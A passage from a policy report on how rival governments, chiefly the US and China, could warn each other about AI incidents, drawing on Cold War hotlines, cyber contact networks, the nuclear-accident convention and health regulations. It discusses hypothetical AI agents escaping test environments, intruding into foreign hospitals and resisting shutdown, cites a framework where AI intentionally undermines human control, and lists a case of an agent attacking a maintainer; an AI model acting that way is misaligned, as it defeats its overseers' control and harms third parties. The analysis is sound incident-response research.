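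Other explanations concern China's political system. Lower-ranking officials have little authority to speak for the government, and direct contact with foreigners could expose them to charges of foreign influence. The political scientist Victor Cha told The Christian Science Monitor that Chinese officials also want to avoid taking blame or delivering bad news. As a result, officials may not want to talk until the top leaders have decided what to do, which can take days.

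These explanations call for different remedies. If officials lack authority, the two governments can agree in advance on what a duty officer may receive and acknowledge. Ruhl suggests a text-based hotline that lets the receiving side confirm receipt of a message without formally replying. The risk reduction centres already work much like this, because senior officials do not have to approve each standard notice. But a better procedure will not get leaders to respond if they are staying silent on purpose.

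Even then, a written warning may be enough. In 1999 Clinton could not speak to Jiang until Jiang agreed, but a duty officer could have accepted a written explanation at once. If A's laboratory finds that its agent is inside B's hospitals, A's warning is useful as soon as B's technicians read it, whether or not B's leaders are willing to talk. Ignoring the warning would mainly hurt B. A request for help, however, works only if the other side acts on it. In 2016 the Chinese ship acknowledged the American messages but still kept the drone for the time being. Similarly, if B discovers the intrusion first and asks A to stop the agent, an acknowledgement from A would not protect the patients.

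China does talk quickly on its border with India, where at least six hotlines connect local commanders. China Brief describes these as the only Chinese hotlines that work without the 48-hour procedure. The commanders know the ground and deal with small incidents before they become political. Elmgren and Koh would similarly put an AI channel in civilian agencies, because military contacts are often among the first that China cuts. Politics still affects lower-level channels. China set up a naval hotline with Vietnam when relations were good, but did not answer calls from the Philippines when relations were bad.

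China Brief offers a more reassuring interpretation, that Beijing's silence means its leaders see no immediate danger of escalation. An American commander would be unwise to count on that during a crisis, because silence could equally mean that the leaders are angry or undecided.

### What carries over to AI incidents

Constant staffing and frequent tests are the easiest practices to copy because they cost little, reveal no secrets and work for any subject. The United States and China could use both in the AI incident channel they agreed to in September 2026, even before they settle what counts as an incident. Staff on constant duty would also have read OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sooner.

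Routine traffic is harder to copy because no AI treaty generates thousands of notices a year. Elmgren and Koh propose regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the channel active. Ruhl suggests an AI version of the 1971 agreement, with advance notice of major training runs or new military AI systems. That would produce traffic but require both governments to reveal plans they currently keep secret. Reports of minor incidents that a company has already made public would be an easier start. Judging by the 26 cybersecurity notifications in six years, a purely voluntary exchange could easily lapse.

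Yearly reviews would suit AI incidents well, because officials could go through closed cases calmly and learn how the other side investigates. But they would have less shared evidence than the two navies did. After a near-collision, both crews have seen the same manoeuvre, whereas usually only one side has the logs that explain an AI agent's behaviour. The reviewers would have to agree on what that side should show.

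A narrow scope helped the naval agreement and the risk reduction centres stay out of larger political disputes. Elmgren and Koh want a similarly narrow scope for AI, which would exclude attribution disputes and any attack that a government has already attributed to a state. But in the first hours of the hospital case, B does not know whether it faces an accident or an attack, so it cannot tell whether the channel applies. The 1971 agreement avoids this problem by covering unexplained events. An AI agreement could likewise define its scope by what has happened, such as the loss of a hospital network, and leave the cause to be established later.

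The signals and rules of conduct in the 1972 agreement could apply to uncrewed ships and aircraft, but they are of little use against an agent hidden inside a computer network.

The duty to render a stray weapon harmless would be very valuable for AI, but it is the hardest to meet. A nuclear-armed state tracks its warheads and has people trained to disable them, but A's government would depend on the laboratory to stop the agent. Even OpenAI at first missed one version of the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. If an agent ran on a copied open-weight model on someone else's machines, A might be unable to stop it. A realistic duty would be to make every effort to find and stop the agent, and to tell B promptly if those efforts fail.

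## What can be adapted from cyber, nuclear-accident and epidemic reporting?

The Cold War agreements mostly covered weapons and ships that belonged to governments. In the hospital case, the accident starts inside a company, and A's government may be among the last to hear of it. Governments already must warn each other about some harms that start outside government, such as an accident at a privately owned nuclear plant or an outbreak of a new disease. They have also built contact networks for computer intrusions, which are more similar to an escaped AI agent, but these networks are almost entirely voluntary.

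### Contact networks for cyber incidents

The White House's *FACT SHEET* describes three communication links that the American and Russian presidents approved in June 2013. The national emergency teams that coordinate each country's response to computer intrusions would exchange technical indicators. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal inquiries about serious incidents. A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

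The United States and China made a different arrangement in September 2015. According to the US Department of Justice, they promised to respond to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to report on the progress of their investigations. They also agreed on a hotline for problems that come up while one side is handling such a request, according to the White House text quoted in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red CyberPhone*. In the hospital case, B would first have to send an ordinary request, and could use the hotline only if the response went wrong.

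The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including the United States and Russia but not China. Since 2013, the OSCE has asked each state to name a contact point as part of its cyber measures. The United Nations directory of contact points is open to every state. Under its founding text, which UN members agreed on in 2023, a government can name both a diplomatic and a technical contact.

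| | US–Russia, 2013 | US–China, 2015 | OSCE | UN directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A cyber incident of national concern | Trouble with an earlier request for help | Left to each state | An urgent or significant incident, as each state judges it |
| Deadline | None | "Timely" responses, with no number of hours | None for incidents; 30 days to report a change of contact | None for incidents; 48 hours to answer a contact test |
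| Sender | Risk reduction centres, emergency teams or senior officials | Law enforcement and security ministries | National contact point | Diplomatic or technical contact |
| Content | Formal inquiries and technical indicators | Requests for information and assistance | Left to each state | As much as the sender can give about the incident, and how urgent it is |
| Follow-up | A regular working group | Updates on investigations, and a dialogue twice a year | Expert meetings at least three times a year | An estimate of when a fuller answer will come, and a named agency for the case |

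None of the four requires a government to report an incident that began on its own territory. In the hospital case, A could take part in all four and still lawfully not report the incident.

### What happened when Washington used the Russian channel

The best-documented message on any of these networks is a warning that the United States sent Russia on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election. Russia Matters says it was sent over the leaders' hotline set up in 1963, but CyberScoop reports that it went over the link between the risk reduction centres. In a passage quoted by NBC Philadelphia, the United States told Russia that the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace and that it would hold Russia to that standard.

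The Senate Intelligence Committee later learned that the two sides had exchanged eight messages, four each, of which only three had substance. The first mentioned the scanning of state election systems. In another, the United States supplied technical details of the activity. Russia replied that it had no connection with the activity and had also been a victim of some of it.

An innocent government could have sent the same reply as a guilty one, so the reply gave Washington almost no new evidence. Russia would have had to add something investigators could check, such as its own logs of the intrusions it said it had suffered. A's government would face the same problem after the hospital attack if it offered only a denial.

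CyberScoop also reports that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, thought the Russian activity had since declined. By then President Obama had warned Vladimir Putin in person and the United States had publicly accused Russia, so nobody can isolate the effect of the October message. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the Senate committee that using the line was not escalatory, and she saw it as a way to address Russia's frequent complaint that Washington was not using the official channels. If both states have agreed on a channel and a message arrives through it, the recipient at least can't use that complaint as an excuse for not answering.

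Electrospaces' *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) argues that the channel was meant for exchanging technical information about intrusions that could be mistaken for deliberate attacks, not for such warnings. An escaped AI agent fits that purpose much better than election interference does. Washington was warning a government it had already accused, while B would be asking A about an incident A might not know about. If B also threatened retaliation in the same message, A would probably answer more slowly and guardedly.

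In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States suspended the presidential commission whose working group was supposed to support the Russian channel. The channel still worked two years later.

The Chinese arrangement has left less of a public record. Ministers met in December 2015 to review how promptly and how well each side answered requests, according to the US Department of Justice (2015). A document from the National Security Archive shows that by mid-2016 the two sides had agreed on procedures for the hotline and planned to test it before September. It is unclear whether they ran the test. China Daily's *Third US-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) covers the ministers' third meeting, held in December 2016. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity.

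### Does the UN directory work?

The UN directory opened in May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. The number had reached 116 by February 2025 (Digital Watch, *Agenda item 5*, 2025) and exceeded 120 by October (Digital Watch, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025). More than a third of UN members were therefore still not listed.

Several rules in the founding text would suit AI incidents. Acknowledging a message does not mean agreeing with it. Telling a state that someone is using its territory for a wrongful act does not in itself imply that the state is responsible. Contacts keep what they exchange confidential unless both sides agree to share it. A government can therefore ask a question, or confirm that it has received one, without committing to an account of what happened. This could help where junior officials are afraid to speak for their government.

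There is also a simple procedure for the first exchange, which a duty officer could follow at any hour without asking a minister. The caller gives a name and affiliation, describes the incident as fully as possible, says how urgent it is, and proposes a channel and a lead agency. The other side answers at once if it can. Otherwise it promises to look into the matter and, where appropriate, estimates when it will reply.

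However, each government decides whether and how to respond. The UN's disarmament office tests the contacts every six months by asking them to confirm a message within 48 hours. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) reports that the limit was 24 hours in the first test, in June 2024. Either limit would be too slow for an active AI agent, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. A wrong telephone number can also stay in the directory for months between tests. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, had found that older directories contained outdated contact details and lacked records, and that their managers often did not know whether members used them.

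States held the first simulation exercise in March 2025. That month the disarmament office also circulated an example message template, but Dominioni writes that states still have to agree on a standard one. According to the founding text, a template should remain usable when some information is missing. That would matter after an AI incident, because requiring the sender to name a cause could delay the warning for weeks.

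At a UN meeting in July 2026, Argentina's delegate said that successful tests of the directory are not enough if states lack the confidence to use it in a real incident, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Australia's delegate warned against overwhelming contacts with requests. Vanuatu's delegate described the burden of running several overlapping networks with the same few officials, and asked for clear guidance on what each channel is for. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) treats the directory as a resource for states that lack other contacts. A separate global directory for AI would add to the burden that Vanuatu described, so states could instead add an AI category to the existing one.

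The directory also does not include companies. Dominioni reports that proposals for dedicated private-sector contacts met with caution, including from China and the United States. The omission is serious if a laboratory's agent attacks a hospital, because A's technical contact could receive B's message within minutes and still not know which laboratory to call.

### How emergency teams share evidence without naming a culprit

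National computer emergency teams can begin to limit the damage before anyone has established who is to blame. Suppose B's team tells A's team that someone has been logging in to a hospital server from three IP addresses in A since 4.10 a.m., gives the account name used, and asks A's team to find and stop whoever controls the addresses. A's team can start work with that information, and B's team hasn't had to accuse anyone.

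The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed that responders can slow a cyber attack long before governments publicly attribute it. The self-spreading program locked computers around the world, including in English hospitals. A security researcher stopped much of its spread on the first day by registering an internet address that the program checked. The United States publicly blamed North Korea seven months later. In its advice on AI crises, Chatham House cites the attack as an example of how technical experts can work together outside the constraints of ordinary diplomacy.

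Teams also mark how far a recipient may pass on what they send. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, the international association of incident response teams:

- Red: only for the individuals who receive it.
- Amber: for people in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- Green: for the wider security community, but not the public.
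- Clear: for anyone.

B could mark the intruder's addresses green so that hospitals elsewhere can block them, and mark the weakness in its own servers red. The labels are only requests, so if B sends A details of a weakness that B has not yet repaired, it has to assume that A's intelligence services may read them.

In some cases rivals could compare indicators without disclosing them. Each side would run a value, such as a stolen access token, through the same one-way function, which produces a string that nobody can practically reverse. If the two strings match, both sides hold the same token. OpenAI and Hugging Face could have found their matching credentials this way. The method works for long random values but not for ordinary internet addresses. The older and still common type has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer can run them all through the function to find the match.

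Such cooperation depends on each team being a genuine emergency team. In 2015 a UN expert group recommended that states not attack each other's emergency teams or use their own for malicious activity. This norm is voluntary, and some teams have close ties to their country's security services. Several governments have also proposed making cooperation between emergency teams a separate UN confidence-building measure, but other governments have not taken up the proposal.

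An emergency team can confirm that an address belongs to a laboratory, but it cannot promise B's admirals that A is not preparing an attack. Under the UN text, technical contacts speak to their counterparts abroad and diplomats speak to theirs. The text encourages the two contacts within each country to coordinate but does not require it. During the naval standoff, B's technicians might suspect a runaway test within an hour while its admirals still thought it was an attack. B would need a rule that its technicians report such a finding to the admirals at once.

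Tonga's delegate gave a more encouraging example at the July 2026 meeting. When attackers hit the country's health system in 2025, Tonga got help quickly because it already had relationships with partners. It later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly attributing the attack. These governments already trusted each other, unlike B and A.

### The nuclear-accident convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening. In September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

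*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) uses Chernobyl as an example of a disaster that overcame political resistance to rules experts already wanted. A treaty followed within five months, which is very fast. Voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had issued the year before, helped.

The convention applies when an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect radiation safety in another state. Article 1 covers the activities of companies under a state's jurisdiction as well as the state's own. If an AI agreement contained the same clause, A would have to warn B about the laboratory's agent even though the intrusion does not legally count as A's act.

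The state where a nuclear accident happens must notify the affected states and the IAEA "forthwith", with no fixed deadline in hours. The first notice covers what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. Under Article 5, the state then supplies the information it has on the facility, the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures. It also reports the "assumed or established cause", so it can give a provisional explanation and correct it later. The state must keep the information up to date and, as far as is reasonably practicable, promptly answer questions from affected states. Its contact point must be available at all hours.

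The main duty to report does not cover nuclear weapons, although Article 3 invites states to report other nuclear accidents voluntarily. In the 1980s, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states all said they would report weapons accidents. Governments might accept a similar division for AI, with mandatory reporting for civilian laboratories and voluntary reporting for military systems. This would exempt some of the most dangerous accidents from mandatory reporting, but rivals might not sign anything stricter.

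Serious cross-border releases are so rare that the convention's record is hard to judge. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that no government had reported. France's radiation safety institute calculated from the measurements and weather data that the ruthenium had most likely come from between the Volga and the Urals, in Russia. Russia denied that its nuclear plants were the source. The amounts posed no health risk in Europe, so even a state that knew of the release could have argued that it did not have to notify anyone. The convention leaves that judgement to the state where the accident happens, which has the most to lose from reporting it.

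The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale ranks events from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. It helps governments explain an accident to the public and does not determine when they must notify each other. Japan first rated the March 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then at level 5, and a month after it began at level 7. If warning its neighbours had depended on a correct rating, they would have waited a month. An AI severity scale would have the same weakness as a trigger for warnings, since the loss of one hospital server may be the first sign of a much wider intrusion.

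### The health regulations

China reported the first outbreak of SARS to the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003, about three months after the earliest known cases. Two years later, WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state. A government has to assess an unusual health event on its territory with four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
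2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to two or more of the four questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Of the 16 combinations of answers, 11 include at least two yeses, so the test favours reporting. Governments must always notify WHO of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. None of the questions is about where the disease came from or who is to blame, so a government can complete the test while the cause is still unknown.

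National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify WHO. The limit on assessment would be especially useful for AI. OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach by 12 August. A combined 72-hour limit would have required it to warn Australia by 15 August, almost four weeks before it did.

The notification comes from a national focal point that WHO can reach at all times. The government then keeps sending what it learns, including laboratory results, case numbers, deaths and the measures it has taken. It also has to report difficulties and any help it needs. If the same duty applied to AI incidents, a government would have to report when an AI laboratory cannot stop its agent.

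WHO may consider reports from other sources, such as news media and doctors, without waiting for the government. It must ask the state concerned to verify any that point to a possible international emergency. The state has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request and to send the information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the risk. If the state refuses the offer and the danger is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other states.

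At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, outside reporting prompted a response from China under this procedure, but WHO could not compel a full one. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received an answer on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome more than a week before a Chinese scientist's team made it public on 11 January.

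The origin of the virus is still in dispute. Chatham House warns that contested accounts of it increased political division and made it harder to build a better response for next time. Laboratories still used the genome to develop tests despite the dispute, just as B's hospitals could block an AI agent before anyone agreed on who had released it.

### What if nobody outside can see the accident?

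The Soviet Union could not hide Chernobyl for long because the wind carried radioactive material to Sweden. A contagious disease likewise shows up in travellers. The mix of radioactive substances may also show investigators what kind of plant released them, and a virus's genome can link cases in different countries.

A stray AI agent may leave no comparable sign of its origin. The victim's logs may lead only to a rented server, and the victim may never check them. A right like WHO's to demand verification would not have helped Australia between June and September, because nobody there knew there was anything to verify.

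It would help more once a victim had noticed an intrusion. B could send A indicators of the intrusion, and A would have to acknowledge them and share what it knew within 24 hours. A would need current contacts at its laboratories and cloud companies, which would need to keep searchable records. Even then, A could miss evidence and truthfully report that it had found nothing. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts.

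No international body does for AI what WHO does for epidemics. An international office could collect reports from security firms, cloud companies and victims, and ask governments about them without each question looking like an accusation from a rival. But governments would hesitate to send it details of weaknesses in their own networks, and spies would target it. The United States and China could begin by giving each other the right to ask questions directly.

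### Have governments been punished for reporting early?

South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, soon named Omicron, to WHO on 24 November 2021. Within days the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that this amounted to punishing the country for detecting new variants quickly. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands before the restrictions began. The International Health Regulations require governments to give WHO their reasons for such restrictions, but set no penalty for unjustified ones.

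A government may have good reasons to restrict travel before it knows how dangerous a variant is, so the restrictions were not necessarily meant as a punishment, but they harmed the country that reported the variant just as much as if they had been. Similarly, if a state reported an escaped AI agent, other governments might ban the laboratory's products, and the state might be blamed for earlier intrusions that had nothing to do with the agent.

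A calculation shows why this matters more for AI than for disease. Let *R* be the harm a government suffers by reporting an accident, *H* the harm it suffers if others later discover that it hid the accident, and *p* the chance that they do. A government that considers only harm to itself will report when *R* is less than *p* × *H*. If discovery would do it four times as much harm as an honest report, it will report only when it puts the chance of discovery above 25%. That chance is close to 100% for a fast-spreading disease, but may be only a few per cent for an AI agent that has entered a foreign database undetected.

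The 2026 cases show that companies do not always follow this calculation. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach and Anthropic reported the false police tip, although neither victim had noticed anything. Both companies faced public complaints, mostly about the delay, which gives developers a reason to report sooner. But a developer that had kept quiet might have faced no complaints, and rival governments would have more to hide than these two companies did.

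An agreement could make reporting less risky by promising that a prompt warning will not count as an admission of responsibility, as the UN directory's founding text already does for inquiries. The promise should not excuse the harm itself, since attackers could otherwise avoid blame by falsely claiming a malfunction. The agreement could also keep the first message confidential, but other possible victims would then need a separate warning that omits the first victim's details.

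Governments can also make discovery more likely through regular outside checks of developers' records and better monitoring by potential victims. METR's review of Anthropic's tests has already led to the discovery of one intrusion that the company had missed.

### What would carry over to AI incidents

| System | What transfers | What must change | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber contact networks | Separate technical and diplomatic contacts; acknowledgement without admission; regular tests | Answers within hours; unannounced tests at night and on weekends; a route from the government to the laboratory | A bare denial, which an innocent and a guilty state can both send |
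| Emergency teams | Indicators without a named culprit; labels that limit onward sharing | Developers take part; technical findings reach military commanders at once | Assurance about a government's intentions; labels as protection against a rival's spies |
| Nuclear-accident convention | A state's duty to warn about private companies; notice of likely harm; a provisional cause | A fixed number of hours in place of "forthwith"; a threshold based on harm to computer systems and services | Reliance on neighbours to detect an accident that a state conceals |
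| Health regulations | Questions that ignore blame; a time limit on assessment; a right to ask about outside reports | A much shorter clock for an active agent; a body or counterpart to do the asking | Verification when nobody has noticed the intrusion; protection of the reporting state from costly restrictions |

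## Which events should trigger a warning, and how soon?

The nuclear-accident convention and the health regulations define the events that governments must report. But when the United States and China announced their AI incident channel in September 2026, neither government explained what counts as an AI incident, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Shortly before, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had proposed notices about AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). *США предложили Китаю экстренно сообщать об опасных инцидентах с ИИ* (2026) lists uncontrolled AI agents, use of AI by non-state groups and cyber attacks among the cases under discussion.

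A duty officer deciding whether to send a warning needs a more exact definition. If the definition is too narrow, the officer may not report the intrusion that starts a crisis, but one that is too broad will produce so many warnings that the other side stops reading them.

### Thresholds based on harm

Most existing rules define reportable incidents by the damage they cause. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two laws that require AI companies to report incidents to regulators. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious" incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but sets few numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets a very high threshold for catastrophic risk: a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure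 more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. Some narrower types of incident, such as the theft of a model, must be reported only if they result in death or injury.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* has much lower thresholds, meant for governments. Each side would report an incident that kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs more than $200,000, or seriously breaches or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. These thresholds are easy to check afterwards but harder to use during an incident, since nobody knows ten minutes after a hospital network fails whether the failure will last an hour.

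Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, define an AI incident without using numbers, as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response. A government would not have to wait for damage, because danger is enough to meet the definition. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

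Elmgren and Koh also propose three tiers for using a US-China channel, drawing on a distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, and an incident report as a formal notice to a designated authority. Elmgren and Koh do not set thresholds between the tiers.

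A threshold based on confirmed harm can also delay the warning. In the hospital example, the laboratory in A can see that its agent has left the test environment, but only B can see that patient records have disappeared. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". If the laboratory only has to report confirmed harm, it may have nothing to report until B complains.

### Eight criteria, in order

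Gomez and colleagues designed a framework that allows some warnings before anyone has confirmed harm. They started with 27 possible criteria and kept eight. An assessor works through the eight in order and reaches one of three results: escalate the incident to an international response, send other countries an alert, or discard the case.

1. Was AI a cause? The assessor discards the case if AI clearly played no part, but keeps it open if the evidence is weak.
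2. Is the AI system in scope? Some laws exclude military or national security systems.
3. Has an immediate trigger occurred? There are three: an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained model) and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or stop its system. Any of these leads straight to escalation.
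4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor adds up the harm from related incidents. The time limit for linking them is about 30 days if they share a technical component, 60 days if people used the systems in similar ways, and 90 days if different models behaved alike.
5. How severe is the harm? The assessor escalates if any one type of harm reaches the top two of five levels, "severe" or "catastrophic".
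6. Does the incident's spread across borders require international action? Confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, the assessor escalates even if the incident has stopped spreading.
8. Was there a near miss that could have caused severe harm and could recur elsewhere? If so, the assessor sends an alert. Otherwise the case ends there.

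A case that fails the question about either cause or scope never reaches the immediate triggers. Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten real incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; disinformation planted online for AI models to learn from |
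| Alert (2) | An exposed database of AI agent accounts; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India in which the role of AI was unknown; AI targeting systems that the Israeli military reportedly used; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework worked best on single, severe events in which AI had a clear role. It also escalated problems that a crisis hotline couldn't help with, such as chatbots that harm vulnerable users in many countries. These are a serious matter for regulators, but no government will mistake them for an attack. A crisis protocol could therefore use the framework's immediate triggers and its test for cross-border spread, and leave most of the rest to ordinary cooperation between regulators. The framework escalated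 five in ten cases, but this rate can't be used to estimate how many warnings governments would send, because the researchers chose the cases partly to test the framework's limits.

The immediate triggers would need regular revision. Ruhl warned in 2024 that measures designed only around current AI capabilities would stay relevant for a few months at most.

### What happens to military cases?

Gomez and colleagues propose no excluded domains, but they discarded the Israeli case because it was military. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, likewise describe the scope filter as a check for areas such as military use. Without the exclusion, the Israeli case would have been the most severe of the ten. The researchers expect existing defence and security bodies to handle such cases, and they raise the possibility of a "refer out" route for severe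 ones.

If governments applied that exclusion to a crisis protocol, the protocol would not cover the destroyer that shoots down a patrol aircraft or an AI agent that an intelligence service has lost control of. B also could not apply the exclusion in the first hours of the hospital case, because it would not yet know who is running the agent.

Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world and including military and civilian cybersecurity officials in a separate AI dialogue. This division is reasonable for regular talks, but in an emergency, a warning about the destroyer case would go to a defence telephone line that China has often left unanswered. A single contact point could instead accept every warning and pass it to the right department, so the sender would not have to classify the event first.

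### Two meanings of "adversarial"

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts a narrower group of events, those in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly or impossible, into adversarial and accidental cases. In adversarial cases, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. In accidental cases, people lose control for structural reasons, such as several AI systems interacting too fast for people to oversee them. The scheme covers response and recovery but not detection, verification or geopolitics.

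An event can be "adversarial" in this sense even if no state intended it, as when A's laboratory loses control of an agent that resists shutdown. A warning that used the word without explanation could seriously mislead B into thinking that A was hostile, so a protocol should require warnings to describe the agent's behaviour and the government's role separately.

Gruetzemacher matches incidents to three classes of response. Class 0 includes isolating particular systems and using automatic kill switches. Class 1 includes dividing or shutting down networks and restricting computing power. Class 2 includes shutting down power supplies or disconnecting infrastructure across borders. These measures could alarm a rival. If A suddenly cut its networks off from the rest of the world during the naval standoff, B might conclude that A was preparing for war. A protocol should require notice before any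 Class 1 or Class 2 measure, or immediately afterwards if there is no time.

### Should the channel cover disputed intrusions?

Several researchers want a US-China channel or dialogue to avoid the most political subjects. Elmgren and Koh would limit theirs to technical facts about shared risks, such as malfunctions and theft by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official dialogue to focus on problems such as cybersecurity threats and unreliable AI, and to leave out export controls and access to American models. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, also advises starting with the most tractable areas in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, and points to the short-lived 2015 agreement against stealing trade secrets for commercial gain, in which neither side trusted the other to judge "intent".

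The case for a wider scope is that two governments are unlikely to fight over an event that both accept as a malfunction, but much more likely to fight over an intrusion that one calls an accident and the other calls an attack. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters, reports that the proposed notices could cover any act by an autonomous system that the other side might mistake for an attack. A channel that excluded such acts would seldom carry anything important, though it might last longer for that reason.

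The two positions are easier to reconcile if the rules separate an event from its explanation. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because assessors can rarely determine it at the start and do not need it to decide whether to escalate. Under such rules, B could report that an agent had entered its hospitals and ask for help without accusing A. Even Elmgren and Koh's narrow channel could carry this message, because B has not yet attributed the intrusion to a state.

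The narrow and wider rules lead to different results once B blames A. The narrow rule would move the case to another channel just when both sides most need to compare facts. The wider rule would let the technical exchange continue, but A might see every later question as part of an accusation and stop answering. A compromise would be to let technical staff finish any exchange that began before the attribution, while diplomats argue about blame elsewhere. Neither rule would make governments report their own spying, so many disputed intrusions would still go unreported even if the channel covered them.

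### Near misses, third countries and open models

A near miss, such as an agent taking control of a laboratory's internal service without leaving the laboratory, can reveal a weakness before it causes harm abroad. According to Gomez and colleagues, neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires companies to report a near miss by itself. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries on near misses and on when to combine mandatory thresholds with voluntary reports. A voluntary monthly exchange between rivals would suit most near misses. An urgent warning makes sense only if the failure could soon recur elsewhere, or if the other side may have noticed the attempt and misread it.

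When an incident involves a third country, it may be unclear who must warn whom. Suppose a company in A runs an agent on rented servers in country C, and the agent breaks into a hospital in B. If only C had a duty to warn B, A could stay silent even though its company had the best information. It would be safer for every government that learns of the danger to warn B, since a duplicate message does little harm. Gomez and colleagues also ask whether stopping an incident requires action in another country, which here would give A a reason to contact C. The American proposal could include warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world, according to Tom's Hardware, but a channel between Washington and Beijing would not by itself inform the country being harmed.

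A trigger based on the developer's control works badly for openly released models, because a developer cannot shut down other people's copies once it has published the weights. Read literally, the trigger would apply to every such model permanently from the day of its release. Gomez and colleagues treat open release more usefully in their test for cross-border spread, as one way a harmful capability can reach other users. Warnings should instead follow specific events, such as an agent built on the model breaking into foreign systems or the discovery of a new method that lets it do so. Whoever runs the agent has the most to report, but the original developer may be the first to recognise the behaviour.

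### How much suspicion is enough?

Gomez and colleagues note that escalating on weak evidence may cause needless alarm and reduce confidence in the process, while waiting may allow avoidable harm to spread. A simple rule can balance these costs. Let *p* be the probability that an event is dangerous, *F* the cost of a needless message, and *S* the cost of staying silent about a real danger. Silence then costs *p* × *S* on average. A government should warn when this is more than *F*:

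*p* > *F* / *S*

If silence about a real danger would be 100 times as harmful as a needless warning, the government should warn whenever the probability of danger is above about 1% (exactly 1 in 101). During a naval standoff, silence might be 1,000 times as harmful as a needless warning, and the threshold would fall to about 0.1%.

Such a low threshold produces many false warnings. Out of 100 events that each have a 1% chance of being dangerous, about 99 will prove harmless. If the other side starts to ignore warnings and acts on only a share *r* of them, each warning prevents less harm, and the threshold rises to *F* / (*r* × *S*). For example, if it acts on one warning in ten, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%.

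Suppose A sees 1,000 suspicious events in a year. Ten have a 50% chance of being dangerous, 90 have a 5% chance, and 900 have a 1.5% chance. On average, 23 are dangerous.

- If A warns B about all 1,000 and B acts on every warning, the only cost is 977 needless messages, or 977.
- If A warns only about the 100 most suspicious events and B acts on every warning, about 90 messages are needless and A misses 13 or 14 real dangers. The total cost is about 1,440.
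- If A warns about all 1,000 and B, overwhelmed, acts on only one in ten, the total cost is about 3,050, because B ignores roughly 21 real dangers.

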